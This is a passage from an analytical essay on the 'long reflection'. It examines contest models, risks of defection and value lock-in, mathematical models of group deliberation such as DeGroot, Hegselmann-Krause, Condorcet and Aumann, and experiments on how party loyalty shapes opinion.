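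Contestants may also overestimate how much their own efforts achieve, as a movement might overestimate its powers of persuasion. According to *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), greater overconfidence raises spending if overconfidence is low relative to the number of players, and lowers it if overconfidence is already high. In the first case, total spending can exceed the value of the prize. In both cases, greater overconfidence draws in more contestants.

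### Dividing the prize

The rivals might have less reason to fight if they could share what they are competing for. MacAskill's idea of giving everyone an equal portion of the universe and letting them trade relies on this. Its success depends on how much more people want when they already have a lot.

If twice as much is always twice as good, factions in the model spend the same amount on fighting whether they share the galaxies or one of them wins them all. This is because a faction will spend as much to gain an extra 1 per cent of the galaxies as to gain an extra 1 per cent chance of owning them all. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, show that when rivals share a prize and each further unit matters less than the one before, the fraction of the prize they spend on fighting falls towards zero as the prize grows, under fairly general conditions.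 For example, if a faction's satisfaction rises with the square root of the amount it receives, a prize 100 times larger attracts only 10 times as much spending.

This may help explain why, as Tullock noticed, lobbyists often spend very little compared with the value of the favours they seek. But when the prize is small, rivals who badly need even small gains may spend more than the whole prize is worth.

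The reachable universe is so large that dividing it could satisfy many people. A person who wants a comfortable life for her descendants would be content with a tiny part of one galaxy. But a utilitarian who thinks that two happy worlds are exactly twice as good as one would always want more. And someone who believes that slavery is wrong everywhere will not accept it in half the universe in return for control of the other half. People who want wealth are therefore likely to be easier to satisfy with a share than people with strong moral convictions, who would have a great deal of influence in a long reflection.

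### Can the pause begin, and can it hold?

The contest model assumes that nobody seizes power before the discussion ends. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker doubts that humanity could become safe enough for a long reflection without first making the decisions the reflection was meant to examine. He also doubts that anyone could stop a group from ending the reflection early.

His example of the first problem is nuclear war. The technology is well understood, and most of the danger comes from politics. Removing the danger altogether might require a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But how to govern the world is one of the largest questions a long reflection would have to consider. The same problem arises if people enhance their intelligence to reflect better, or extend their lives so that those who make the sacrifices live to see the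 result. By doing so, they would already have answered questions about what human beings should become.

Those who win power during this first stage would then shape the discussion. Stocker points out that Aristotle's defence of slavery came from a society that depended on slaves. If humanity reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious machines, philosophers living in comfort afterwards would have a strong motive to conclude that those minds had not mattered.

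The EA Forum's entry on the long reflection takes the objection further, suggesting that if every gain in safety may reduce our freedom to choose later, it may make little sense to divide the future into one stage for safety and another for reflection. Ord can reply that the loss need not be large. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes from *The Precipice*, he rejects a politically uniform world with a single point of control, because it might become totalitarian or permanently lock in bad values. He guesses that humanity could be safer with the "bare minimum" of binding international rules, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Such rules would decide much less than a world government would, but they would still need inspectors and enforcement, and whoever controlled these would begin the reflection with an advantage.

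The second problem is that a group may defect early. If settling the galaxy first brings a large enough gain, a group has a selfish reason not to wait. A group with better motives may also move early to stop a worse one. Stocker compares this to the Allies' position in the Second World War. It may have been rational for them to build nuclear weapons before the Axis powers could, even though the weapons endangered humanity.

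Suppose, for illustration, that a completed reflection is worth 100 to a group, breaking the pause first is worth 60, and being left behind is worth 10. The group should wait if it thinks the chance of someone else breaking the pause is below about 44 per cent. If there are nine other groups, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking it, the combined chance is about 37 per cent, so the group should wait. With nineteen others, the chance rises to about 62 per cent, and the group should break the pause first even if it would prefer to see the reflection completed.

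Stocker concludes that if everyone knows they would gain by breaking the pause, everyone will also know that it cannot last. This follows if going first is worth more than a completed reflection. If it is worth less, as in the example, trust can survive, but it becomes harder to maintain with each additional group and century. The temptation will also vary by technology. A participant in an online discussion of the long reflection thought it unrealistic to forbid treatments that prevent ageing, since almost everyone would want them, but thought people might delay a technology that is very expensive and offers them little personally. Settling distant stars probably fits that description better than most of the decisions a long reflection would need to postpone.

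Stocker thinks that only authoritarian institutions could prevent defection, which brings back the first problem. He considers one way out, making the reflection very short. By one estimate, all human thinking so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, while a computer the size of a planet might perform 10⁴² every second. If computing power can settle moral questions, a machine might answer them within days, before anyone had time to defect. But he objects that humanity could make irreversible mistakes while building the machine. A shorter reflection would also start the struggle earlier, because factions would compete over what the machine should calculate and whose values it should start from.

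### A reflection that nobody can end

Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, quotes Stocker with approval and adds an argument about ordinary social change. Most irreversible changes begin with many small choices that influence one another, rather than with a dramatic decision such as launching a starship. Within a few decades, the combined effect of these choices may be too expensive to undo. For example, a country that builds its suburbs around the car could in principle rebuild them all, but nobody expects it to.

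Hanson argues that if a long reflection is to prevent irreversible change, somebody will have to control these small choices too. That would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or deflecting an asteroid, and he thinks it would amount to world government. Ord's bare minimum of rules does not fully answer this objection, because he offers it as a way to become safe, which is a different task from keeping society from drifting for ten thousand years.

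Hanson also suggests that generations who had known only a static world devoted to discussing values might come to see it as proper, or even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and it might continue forever.

Much depends on the voting rule for ending the reflection. If twenty blocs must all agree to end it, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only about 12 per cent. Repeated votes would help if the blocs sometimes changed their minds, but not if one of them made its living from the reflection, as its officials and professional thinkers might. A veto also gives a bloc power, because the bloc can demand concessions in return for giving it up. A simple majority rule would remove this danger but would let 51 per cent of people commit everyone else to an irreversible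 future.

One participant in the online discussion of Hanson's post thought his standard was too strict. A long reflection could allow changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as people kept seeking the truth about where to go in the long run and firmly refused changes that were irreversible even in principle. The reply was that whether a change is reversible depends on how much people would sacrifice to undo it and how well they could coordinate. Hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if people will accept any sacrifice, but if they will accept only a moderate one, the ban covers much of ordinary life. Advocates of the long reflection would therefore have to say how much sacrifice they would accept, and factions would have good reason to fight over the definition.

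Another participant noted that most human societies changed very slowly before the Industrial Revolution, and that many political movements today try to slow or reverse change. People may therefore accept a static world more easily than Hanson suggests. This makes it more plausible that a long reflection could survive, but it also supports his fear that people might never want to leave it.

Other participants conceded that an endless reflection was a real danger but still preferred it to the likely alternatives, which included destruction by artificial intelligence and a future in which competition wore away everything people now value. Hanson disagreed. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of computer copies of human minds, and he told his critics he would rather have that world, without any constraints, than an eternal reflection. He said it contained a great deal that he valued,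 probably more than the present world does. Part of this dispute is therefore about values, the kind of disagreement a long reflection is supposed to resolve.

Hanson's case is strongest against a reflection that forbids nearly all lasting change until nearly everyone agrees. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think more about especially important decisions. Ord's wording also allows a narrower reflection, since he asks people to be sufficiently confident about their broad aims before each bold and potentially irreversible action. A reflection that postponed only a short list of actions and had a fixed date for review would avoid much of what Hanson fears, though it would also allow more drift in everything else.

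### A movement that seizes the moment

Stocker's and Hanson's arguments don't depend on people's values changing suddenly. Wei Dai began to fear in 2019 that values might change suddenly. His father had lived through China's Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong launched in 1966 and in which young Red Guards publicly humiliated teachers, officials and others they accused of disloyalty. His father used to tell him to look out for the next one. Wei Dai had long thought it absurd to worry about such a thing in the West, but he changed his mind as he watched political arguments in American universities.

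Wei Dai's explanation starts from the rewards people get for displaying virtue. Others trust and admire those who seem to hold the right values, and the easiest way to seem to hold them is to actually hold them. But the values that earn admiration can change quickly. When more people display a value, others feel pressure to display it more strongly, and children grow up believing what their parents first said for show. Experiments on party loyalty provide some evidence of how much people's groups shape their opinions. If he is right, large changes in moral opinion may have little to do with philosophers gradually making progress.

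Wei Dai once assumed that if humanity could build a stable world government or coordinate on artificial intelligence, it could take centuries or millennia to decide what to do next. He later feared that a movement like the Red Guards might take control during that time. Such a movement would see no reason for further reflection because it would be convinced that it already knew the truth. It might rush to build a powerful machine that would make its values permanent, even at some risk to everyone's safety.

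Someone replied that such episodes do not last, because societies tend to reject slavery, torture and official racism as they grow richer, and these trends resume after an upheaval. Wei Dai's first answer was that a movement needs power only when permanent decisions become possible, so it does not matter that it would have faded a generation later. If, for illustration, such a movement had a 2 per cent chance each century of taking over and locking in its values, the total risk would be about 6 per cent over three centuries and about 87 per cent over 10,000 years. On these numbers, a longer reflection has more time to correct its mistakes but is much less likely to be completed.

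The second answer was that new technology might stop such episodes from fading. In the Cultural Revolution, many people who kept diaries, including his parents, burned them or had them used as evidence of forbidden thoughts. Eventually people grew exhausted by constant displays of loyalty, and Mao died. A future movement might have records that nobody can burn, machines that can enforce its rules indefinitely, and a leader who doesn't die.

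Another reply was that a movement can do what Mao's followers did only if it controls strong institutions that nobody else can check, and that it is hard to see how any group could gain such control in a country like the United States. This is a good reason to doubt that a Cultural Revolution is likely in a society with independent courts, competing parties and private employers. It is less reassuring about a long reflection, because the institutions that Stocker and Hanson think necessary to prevent defection would be strong, worldwide and hard to check. If a movement captured them, no rival state could oppose it and its critics would have no foreign country to flee to.

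Wei Dai doubted that a long reflection would ever happen, but he was also pessimistic about more direct ways of making advanced artificial intelligence safe, and he thought a long reflection might be worth pushing for anyway.

### If conflict is permanent

These critics all treat political conflict as a way a long reflection could go wrong. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2008), in *Critique as Counter-Hegemonic Intervention*, argues that no society can be free of it. She is replying to radical thinkers who hope that people will one day govern themselves without a state or deep divisions. In her view, every social order excludes other possible orders and expresses a particular structure of power. She also holds that common sense is the result of past political victories that people no longer remember as political. She concludes that a "fully inclusive consensus" is never available.

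Her wider theory explains this by how groups form. People come to see themselves as "we" partly by contrast with a "they", whether the difference is one of class, nation or religion. Particular conflicts may end, but new identities will produce others. Participants in a long reflection might begin as individuals looking for the truth, but they too would soon sort themselves into utilitarians and Kantians, or settlers and conservationists, and care which side won.

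If Mouffe is right, consensus at the end of a long reflection would be a reason for suspicion. Rawls would be suspicious too, but because he expects reasonable people to disagree even when nobody seeks power, whereas Mouffe thinks power helps determine which views seem reasonable. Her claim is hard to test, because she can describe any apparent agreement as a victory that people have stopped noticing. A belief that power helped establish can also still be right and well supported, as in the case of the abolitionists, who won a political victory and had the better arguments.

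Mouffe thinks permanent conflict can be peaceful. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and *On the Political* (2005), she distinguishes enemies, whom people try to destroy, from adversaries, whom they try to defeat while accepting their right to keep defending the opposing view. For her, the task of democratic politics is to turn enemies into adversaries, so that the losers of one contest can organise for the next. Her theory therefore leaves room for limited but useful agreement, since adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality even while they dispute what these mean. She would add that the rules of the contest also exclude some people, and that this exclusion is political too.

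A long reflection that ended in a society of adversaries would have failed if its purpose was to commit humanity to one vision of the future. Such a society might also be poor at protecting those who cannot take part in politics, such as animals and people not yet born. But it would have some of the qualities that advocates of a long reflection want. Dissent would be safe, old mistakes would remain open to challenge, and no faction could lock in its values. *In praise of sluggish politics* (Eagleton, 2024), a review of the political theorist Jonathan White's work, reports White's view that slow deliberation and policy reversals are among democracy's great virtues. On that view, a reflection in which people kept arguing and changing course would be working as it should.

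A party that loses an election can accept the result partly because there will be another election. The final commitment that Ord describes would offer no second chance, so factions that had treated one another as adversaries for a thousand years would have the most reason to become enemies just before that commitment.

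## What do mathematical models say about groups that deliberate for a long time?

Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have modelled groups whose members listen to one another over many rounds and, unlike political factions, do not compete for power. Even in these groups, the outcome often depends on who listens to whom.

Most of the models represent an opinion as a number between 0 and 1. In the dispute about animals, 0 could mean that an animal's pain does not matter in itself, and 1 that it matters as much as similar pain in a human. Each model has a rule for how people change their numbers after hearing from others. Two questions about each rule are whether it leads the group to agree and whether it tends to move opinions toward the truth.

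### Agreement by averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple rule in which, each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including their own. The weights are fixed and express how much each person trusts the others. Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, an MIT lecture, points out that ideal reasoners would not behave like this, but that the rule may suit opinions that aren't strictly beliefs, such as tastes. It is therefore a reasonable first model of how values spread.

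Suppose A gives a weight of 0.8 to her own opinion and 0.1 each to B's and C's. B gives 0.4 to A, 0.5 to himself and 0.1 to C. C gives 0.4 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.5 to herself. A's opinion starts at 1, and the other two opinions start at 0.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| In the long run | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

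The gap between A and the others shrinks to 40 per cent of its previous size each round, so after ten rounds it is about 0.0001.

The consensus depends on each person's long-run influence, the share that their starting opinion contributes to it. A's influence is the sum of the weights that each person gives her, each multiplied by that person's own influence. If A's influence is a, the other two share 1 − a, so a = 0.8a + 0.4(1 − a), which gives a = 2/3. B and C are in identical positions, so each has 1/6. Starting opinions of 1, 0 and 0 therefore end at 2/3. If A had started at 0 and the others at 1, they would have ended at 1/3. In both cases, the consensus is closer to A's starting opinion than to the others'.

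The three reach full consensus, but trust alone determines which view they agree on. They would end at 2/3 whether or not animals matter.

Consensus of this kind is easy to produce. Wolitzky explains that a group will reach it if everyone pays attention to everyone else, directly or through other people, and at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion.

Averaging can also lead a group to the truth. Suppose there is a correct number, and each person's first opinion is that number plus an independent error that is zero on average. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, show that as the group grows, its consensus approaches the correct number if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. The errors of many people then cancel out. But if someone keeps a fixed share of the influence, the same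 share of their error remains in the consensus, and adding more people does not reliably cancel it.

A group can fail this test without anyone intending it. Golub and Jackson note that when attention is mutual and people divide it equally among their contacts, each person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. If each of n citizens listens equally to two neighbours and one national institute, and the institute listens equally to every citizen, the institute has n contacts and each citizen has three. The institute's share of influence is then n/(n + 3n), or one quarter, even though each citizen gives two thirds of their attention to neighbours. The share is the same for a thousand citizens as for ten billion.

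*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that equal influence also helps groups pool what they know in several other models. Golub and Jackson find that how quickly a society agrees is unrelated to whether it finds the truth. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) adds that people who pay extra attention to whoever is popular may agree sooner but on a less accurate answer.

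Even equal influence cancels only the errors that people don't share. If everybody started 0.3 too low because they grew up eating meat, the consensus would also be 0.3 too low. If there is no correct number, as many anti-realists believe, equal influence ensures only that the result reflects everyone's starting view to the same degree. That may be fair, but it doesn't ensure that the group reaches the best-supported answer.

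### Stubborn people and separate camps

People in DeGroot's model have no lasting attachment to the opinions they started with. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this attachment in a 1990 model. In each round, a person's new opinion is g times their first opinion plus (1 − g) times the weighted average of current opinions. If g is 0, the person follows DeGroot's rule, and if g is 1, they always keep their first opinion.

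*Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) repeats an example from Friedkin and Johnsen, whose model lets people stay attached to their initial views. Four people start with opinions of 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third never changes their mind. The group settles at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under DeGroot's rule with the same weights, all four would end at 75, because everyone else listens to the third person, who listens to nobody. Neither result depends on which opinion is true, but attachment to initial views at least keeps the disagreement visible.

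Even a slight attachment to initial opinions can prevent consensus. If A, B and C each have an attachment (g) of 0.2, they settle at about 0.76, 0.47 and 0.47 instead of meeting at 0.67. Hegselmann and Krause state that, given enough mutual influence, such a group reaches consensus only if all the members with some attachment agreed at the start.

Over centuries of reflection, though, people would die and others would replace them. If each child's first opinion is the one their parents ended with, the gap between A's family and the others falls from 1 to 0.29 after one generation, 0.09 after two and 0.03 after three. The families' opinions eventually converge on 2/3, as they would under DeGroot's rule, and A's family still has two thirds of the influence. If schools or churches instead teach every generation the same founding doctrines, the disagreement can last indefinitely.

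Hegselmann and Krause also studied people who listen only to those with similar opinions. Each person averages the opinions within a certain distance of their own, called the confidence bound, and ignores the rest. The researchers gave 625 simulated people random opinions and ran the model with different bounds. In runs that started from the same set of opinions, a bound of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced consensus. Each run settled in fewer than 15 rounds.

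The camps form even though everyone is moving towards people they disagree with. People at the extremes have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards and cluster together. People from the more thinly populated middle then move towards these clusters. Eventually the gap in the middle becomes wider than the confidence bound, and the two sides stop listening to each other. Hegselmann and Krause prove that when everyone has the same bound, such a split is permanent.

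How wide the bound must be for consensus depends on how many people each person can hear. In *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, Fortunato simulated thousands of people and found a threshold of about 0.2 when everybody talks to everybody. The threshold rises to 0.5 when each person's number of contacts stays small as the society grows. Fortunato conjectured that these are the only two values. *A straightforward proof of the critical value in the Hegselmann-Krause model* (2024) states that the probability of consensus approaches certainty in large groups once the bound is at least 0.5.

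Fortunato also modeled a society in which everyone communicates through one central person. If that person updates first in each round, consensus is certain only when the bound is at least two thirds. Agreement could therefore be harder to reach through a single official forum than when people talk to each other directly.

More openness may not always make consensus more likely. *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (2025) concerns nonmonotonic transitions to consensus, in which a change that generally favours agreement can hinder it over part of its range.

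People may also be more open to views on one side of their own than on the other. When Hegselmann and Krause let their simulated people accept opinions further to their right than to their left, the final consensus moved to the right, and it moved further when the imbalance was larger. Wei Dai's fear about competitive displays of virtue has a similar structure. If people hesitate to dismiss anyone who seems more committed than they are, but readily dismiss anyone who seems less committed, a whole population can drift towards the most committed view without any new arguments.

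These versions of the model don't include a correct opinion. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) describes a later version in which Hegselmann and Krause added an attraction to the truth. If everyone feels even a slight attraction, they all find the truth eventually. For example, if each person moves 1 per cent of the remaining distance to the truth in every round, about 37 per cent of the group's average error remains after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. This is the most favourable result for a long reflection in any of these models, because even a weak attraction has time to take effect.

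A steady pull from any other source has the same effect, however. Suppose that in each round, evidence moves everyone 1 per cent of the way towards 1, while the hope of a good post at an institute that favours 0 moves them 3 per cent of the way towards 0. Whatever they believed at first, they will all settle at 0.25, because the institute's preferences influence them three times as much as the evidence does.

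### The Condorcet jury theorem

A group can also decide by voting. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why large electorates might be wise. Suppose voters choose independently between two options, one of which is right, and each voter has the same chance of choosing the right one. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if that chance is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below one half.

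| Independent voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

Unlike DeGroot's rule, majority voting under Condorcet's jury theorem tracks the truth, but it magnifies whatever tendency the voters already have. If free citizens in Aristotle's time were slightly more likely than not to be wrong about slavery, a larger assembly would have been more likely to choose wrongly. Nobody has an independent way to check whether people are right more than half the time on disputed moral questions, and the theorem does not apply if such questions have no right answer.

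Shared loyalties undermine the theorem even when voters are fairly good judges. Suppose the 10,001 voters belong to three equal parties and everyone votes as their party's leader does. There are then only three independent judgements. If each leader is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 51.5 per cent of the time. With 101 equal parties, it would be right about 58 per cent of the time, the same as with 101 independent voters.

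A small faction can change the result if everyone else is closely divided. Suppose 201 of the 10,001 voters always vote together, and this time they back the wrong option. The other 9,800 still vote independently and are each right 51 per cent of the time, but the chance that the majority is right falls from 98 per cent to about 48 per cent. If the other voters were each right 60 per cent of the time, even a bloc of 1,001 backing the wrong option would almost never change the result.

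People who discuss a question share evidence and notice mistakes, which may make each of them more accurate. They also come to make the same mistakes, so their judgements become less independent. The gain in accuracy can outweigh the loss of independence. In a majority vote, a society with only 101 independent judgements, each right 60 per cent of the time, is about as likely to be correct as one with 10,001 independent judgements that are each right 51 per cent of the time.

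The order in which people speak can also affect what a group concludes. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) studies people who speak in turn and interpret what they hear naively, and finds that early speakers have too much influence on the eventual consensus. In a long reflection, the early speakers would be the generations that wrote the first textbooks, so their views could have too much influence on the values humanity settles on.

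### Perfect reasoners and different priors

The models so far give people fairly crude rules to follow. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who reason perfectly about probabilities. They start with the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had seen any evidence, and then receive different evidence about some event. Their updated probabilities for the event become common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the two probabilities must then be equal.

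He illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown. Both people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not be enough, because a figure of 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads in four tosses. But if they keep revising and announcing their figures, the figures will eventually match.

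Neither person's influence matters here, because each responds only to what they can infer from the other's estimate. But two people can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose each sees the result of a different fair coin toss and says how likely it is that the two results match. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once, but they would know for certain whether the results match if they told each other what they had seen. People who exchanged only verdicts during a long reflection could leave evidence unused in the same way.

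The assumption of a common prior is the hardest to accept. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, and observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree. This might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, or these people might suspect each other of biased reasoning. Aumann added that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are in effect exchanging information, but not when their priors differ in some "innate" way.

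Values make this harder. A moral realist can assign a probability to the claim that animal pain matters as much as human pain. Suppose one person starts at 90 per cent and another at 10 per cent, and both think convincing arguments of a certain kind are three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. After five independent arguments of this kind, the second person should be at about 96 per cent, and the two will nearly agree. But suppose the second person thinks people would find such arguments equally convincing whether or not the claim is true, perhaps because evolution made them sympathetic to anything with a face. She will then stay at 10 per cent however many arguments she hears. More arguments of this kind can't settle the disagreement, because the two people disagree about whether such arguments are evidence.

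Aumann's theorem covers people's probabilities, not what they want, so on an anti-realist view it doesn't apply to differences in values. It also requires each person to trust what the other reports, and rivals for power would have good reason to misreport their beliefs.

### Honest scientists who split

Even people who share the same aims, report all their evidence and never lie can end up in opposing camps. O'Connor and Weatherall showed this with simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists who choose between two treatments. The scientists know that the first treatment works half the time. The second is better, but they know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence in the second treatment and uses whichever treatment they think is better. Only trials of the second treatment provide new information. When all the scientists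 fully trust one another's data, they always reach a consensus, usually the correct one.

O'Connor and Weatherall then made each scientist discount a colleague's data more heavily the further apart their levels of confidence were. Suppose one scientist is 60 per cent confident in the new treatment and another is 30 per cent confident. The first tries it and gets good results, which raise her confidence to 88 per cent. The second only partly trusts those results, and rises to 45 per cent. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second scientist will trust the first's next results even less.

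If the mistrust is strong enough, the group splits permanently. The believers are almost certain of the truth, while the sceptics never test the new treatment and ignore data from those who do. Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40 per cent of the simulations ended in true consensus, 10 per cent in false consensus and 50 per cent in a split. They warn that these percentages depend on the settings. The more reliable finding is that stronger mistrust leads to more splits and leaves more people believing something false.

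They compare this with a dispute among doctors over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both sides want to relieve patients' suffering and have access to the same studies. But one side regards the other as quacks, and the other suspects it of serving insurance companies. A follow-up, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), applies the mistrust rule to several issues, so people who disagree about one question may discount each other's evidence on another. Loyal factions could therefore grow out of honest disagreement, before anyone seeks power.

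Trusting everyone isn't a sufficient remedy, because some sources are misleading. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively published misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a model by the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which a community with one permanently biased member does better if the others can learn to discount that member's evidence. They suggest judging sources by whether their results persistently differ from most other people's, and asking a neutral group to review the evidence. In a long reflection, the first method would risk discrediting a lone dissenter who was right, because that person's conclusions would also persistently differ from most other people's.

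The right answer is also probably easier to find in the model than in ethics. A doctor who tries the better treatment sees more patients recover, but someone who comes to believe that animals matter gets no such confirmation. Someone who wrongly believes that they don't matter may never suffer any consequences for the mistake. If people can divide permanently even when acting on the right answer brings better results, they could divide at least as easily over questions where it does not.

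### What more time changes

The models disagree about how much good a longer discussion would do.

| Model | What more time changes | What more time alone cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | Opinions get closer together | Each person's share of influence |
| Friedkin and Johnsen | Opinions move until they settle; new generations may start closer together | Disagreement among people who keep their first views |
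| Bounded confidence | Camps form and become uniform inside | A split between camps |
| Bounded confidence with a pull towards truth | Even a weak pull brings everyone to the truth | The absence of such a pull, or the presence of a rival one |
| Condorcet | Voters may learn to judge better | Errors that come from shared loyalties |
| Aumann | Repeated exchange brings probabilities together | Different priors, or different views of what counts as evidence |
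| O'Connor and Weatherall | Groups with mild mistrust reach consensus, two or three times more slowly than trusting groups | A split caused by strong mistrust |

The models also leave out much of what people would do over several centuries. They might reform their institutions, invent better methods of argument or decide to listen to people they once ignored. Any of these would change the model's rules, and could help far more than extra rounds under the old ones. Other changes could make matters worse. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) cites work finding that averaging can become quite inefficient in societies whose membership keeps changing, because people don't know how accurate their contacts are.

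People may also become less open to others' views over time. Hegselmann and Krause give an example in which one person never changes their mind and the other gives that person's opinion less weight each round. If the weight is 1/2 in round 2, 1/3 in round 3, 1/4 in round 4 and so on, the gap between them still closes, and only 1 per cent of it remains after 100 rounds. If the weights are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never shrinks to less than half its original size, because the second person's openness declines too quickly, even though they never stop listening entirely.

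## Do experiments show people reasoning together or taking sides?

Mathematical models of opinion start from assumptions about how far people trust one another and how strongly loyalty influences them. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure both. In some experiments, people adopt whatever position their party takes. In others, supporters of rival parties spend a weekend discussing immigration and their views end up closer. Differences in who took part, what they knew, and what the organisers wanted from them explain most of the apparent conflict between these results.

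### Party before policy

In *Party Over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) compared the influence of a policy's content with that of a party's endorsement. He recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative American students with strong political views and told them he was studying memory. Each student read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added medical insurance, food stamps, help with housing and two years of college tuition. The harsh version paid $250 a month, with few extras, and ended permanently after a year and a half. Both versions were more extreme than any real American programme.

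Half the students read that 95 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the plan. For the other half, Cohen swapped the two figures. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Party behind the plan | Plan | Liberals' average rating | Conservatives' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
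| Democrats | Harsh | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans | Generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans | Harsh | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked a harsh plan from their own party much better than a generous one from the other side, and conservatives preferred a generous plan from their own party to a harsh one from the other side. Students did have opinions about welfare itself, because when Cohen left the parties out of the report in a second study, liberals preferred the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31, and a small group of conservatives preferred the harsh one. Liberals who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as those who knew little.

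The students said that the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government had influenced them most, and they put the views of Democrats and Republicans near the bottom of the list. In a third study, students who knew the parties' positions still thought about the plans. They remembered as many details as students who didn't know the positions, and wrote down about as many thoughts.

Cohen's last study looked at what those thoughts contained. He gave 49 liberal students a report on a job-training scheme and asked them to write an editorial about it, which they believed would reach real policymakers. Among students who read nothing about the parties, 76 per cent wrote in favour. Among those who read that Democrats opposed the scheme, 71 per cent wrote against it. The second group was more likely to imagine menial work and low wages where the first had imagined good training, and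 Cohen found that the scheme also had different moral connotations for them. Their reasons were sincere, but they would have had different ones if their party had taken the other side.

The visitor comparing two histories of how humanity came to disregard animals would therefore learn little from a record of the arguments, however careful.

The study is limited by its small samples and by Cohen's choice of students with strong party loyalties. He also expected parties to have less influence where an issue's merits are clear and its moral meaning is already fixed, as with abortion. But many of the questions people would consider in a long reflection would be new. For example, few people today have a settled view about whether a thousand copies of one happy mind are a thousand times as good as one copy, so a faction that took up the question early could greatly influence what others understood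 it to mean.

### Can people hear an argument against their own side?

Cohen showed that a party's position can outweigh the content of a policy. He did not show that loyal partisans ignore good arguments, which would be a much bigger problem for a long reflection. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes a September 2021 study in which Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether partisans ignore arguments against their leader's position. More than 5,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden gave their opinions on some of 24 issues. Before answering, some learned their party leader's position, some read an argument against that position, some saw both, and some saw neither.

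In one experiment, some Trump voters read a message saying that the CIA had once concluded that harsh interrogation rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of them also learned that Trump approved of waterboarding. The message changed these voters' views about as much as it changed the others', though it should have had less effect on them if loyalty blocks arguments. The same pattern appeared across most issues and groups.

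Learning a leader's position still moved people towards it, but this effect simply added to the effect of the argument. If an argument moves people half a point in one direction and a leader moves them half a point in the other, they respond to both but end where they began, and an observer might conclude that they had not listened. In the earlier model, evidence and the hope of a good post similarly pulled people in opposite directions. An argument can still move people in its direction overall if it is strong enough or if the leader's influence weakens, which could not happen if they had stopped listening.

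Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and found the results held up. However, conditions in the original study were more favourable to arguments than politics usually is, because participants saw a leader's position without the justifications that friendly newspapers and broadcasters would normally supply.

An old theory holds that people use parties as a shortcut when they lack information or don't want to think hard. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, separated these two explanations in two large experiments. Giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party positions, but getting them to think harder did not. This fits the experiments in which professional philosophers who had to pause and reflect were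 no less swayed by the order of the questions. A long reflection would give people time to think, but that may do little to weaken party loyalty unless they also learn something.

Even the benefit of information has two possible explanations. *Policy over party* (2026), a summary from the NOMIS Foundation, which supports McKay's research, notes that some people may use policy details to make up their own minds, while others may search them for signs of what people like them are supposed to think. The effect also varied a good deal by issue.

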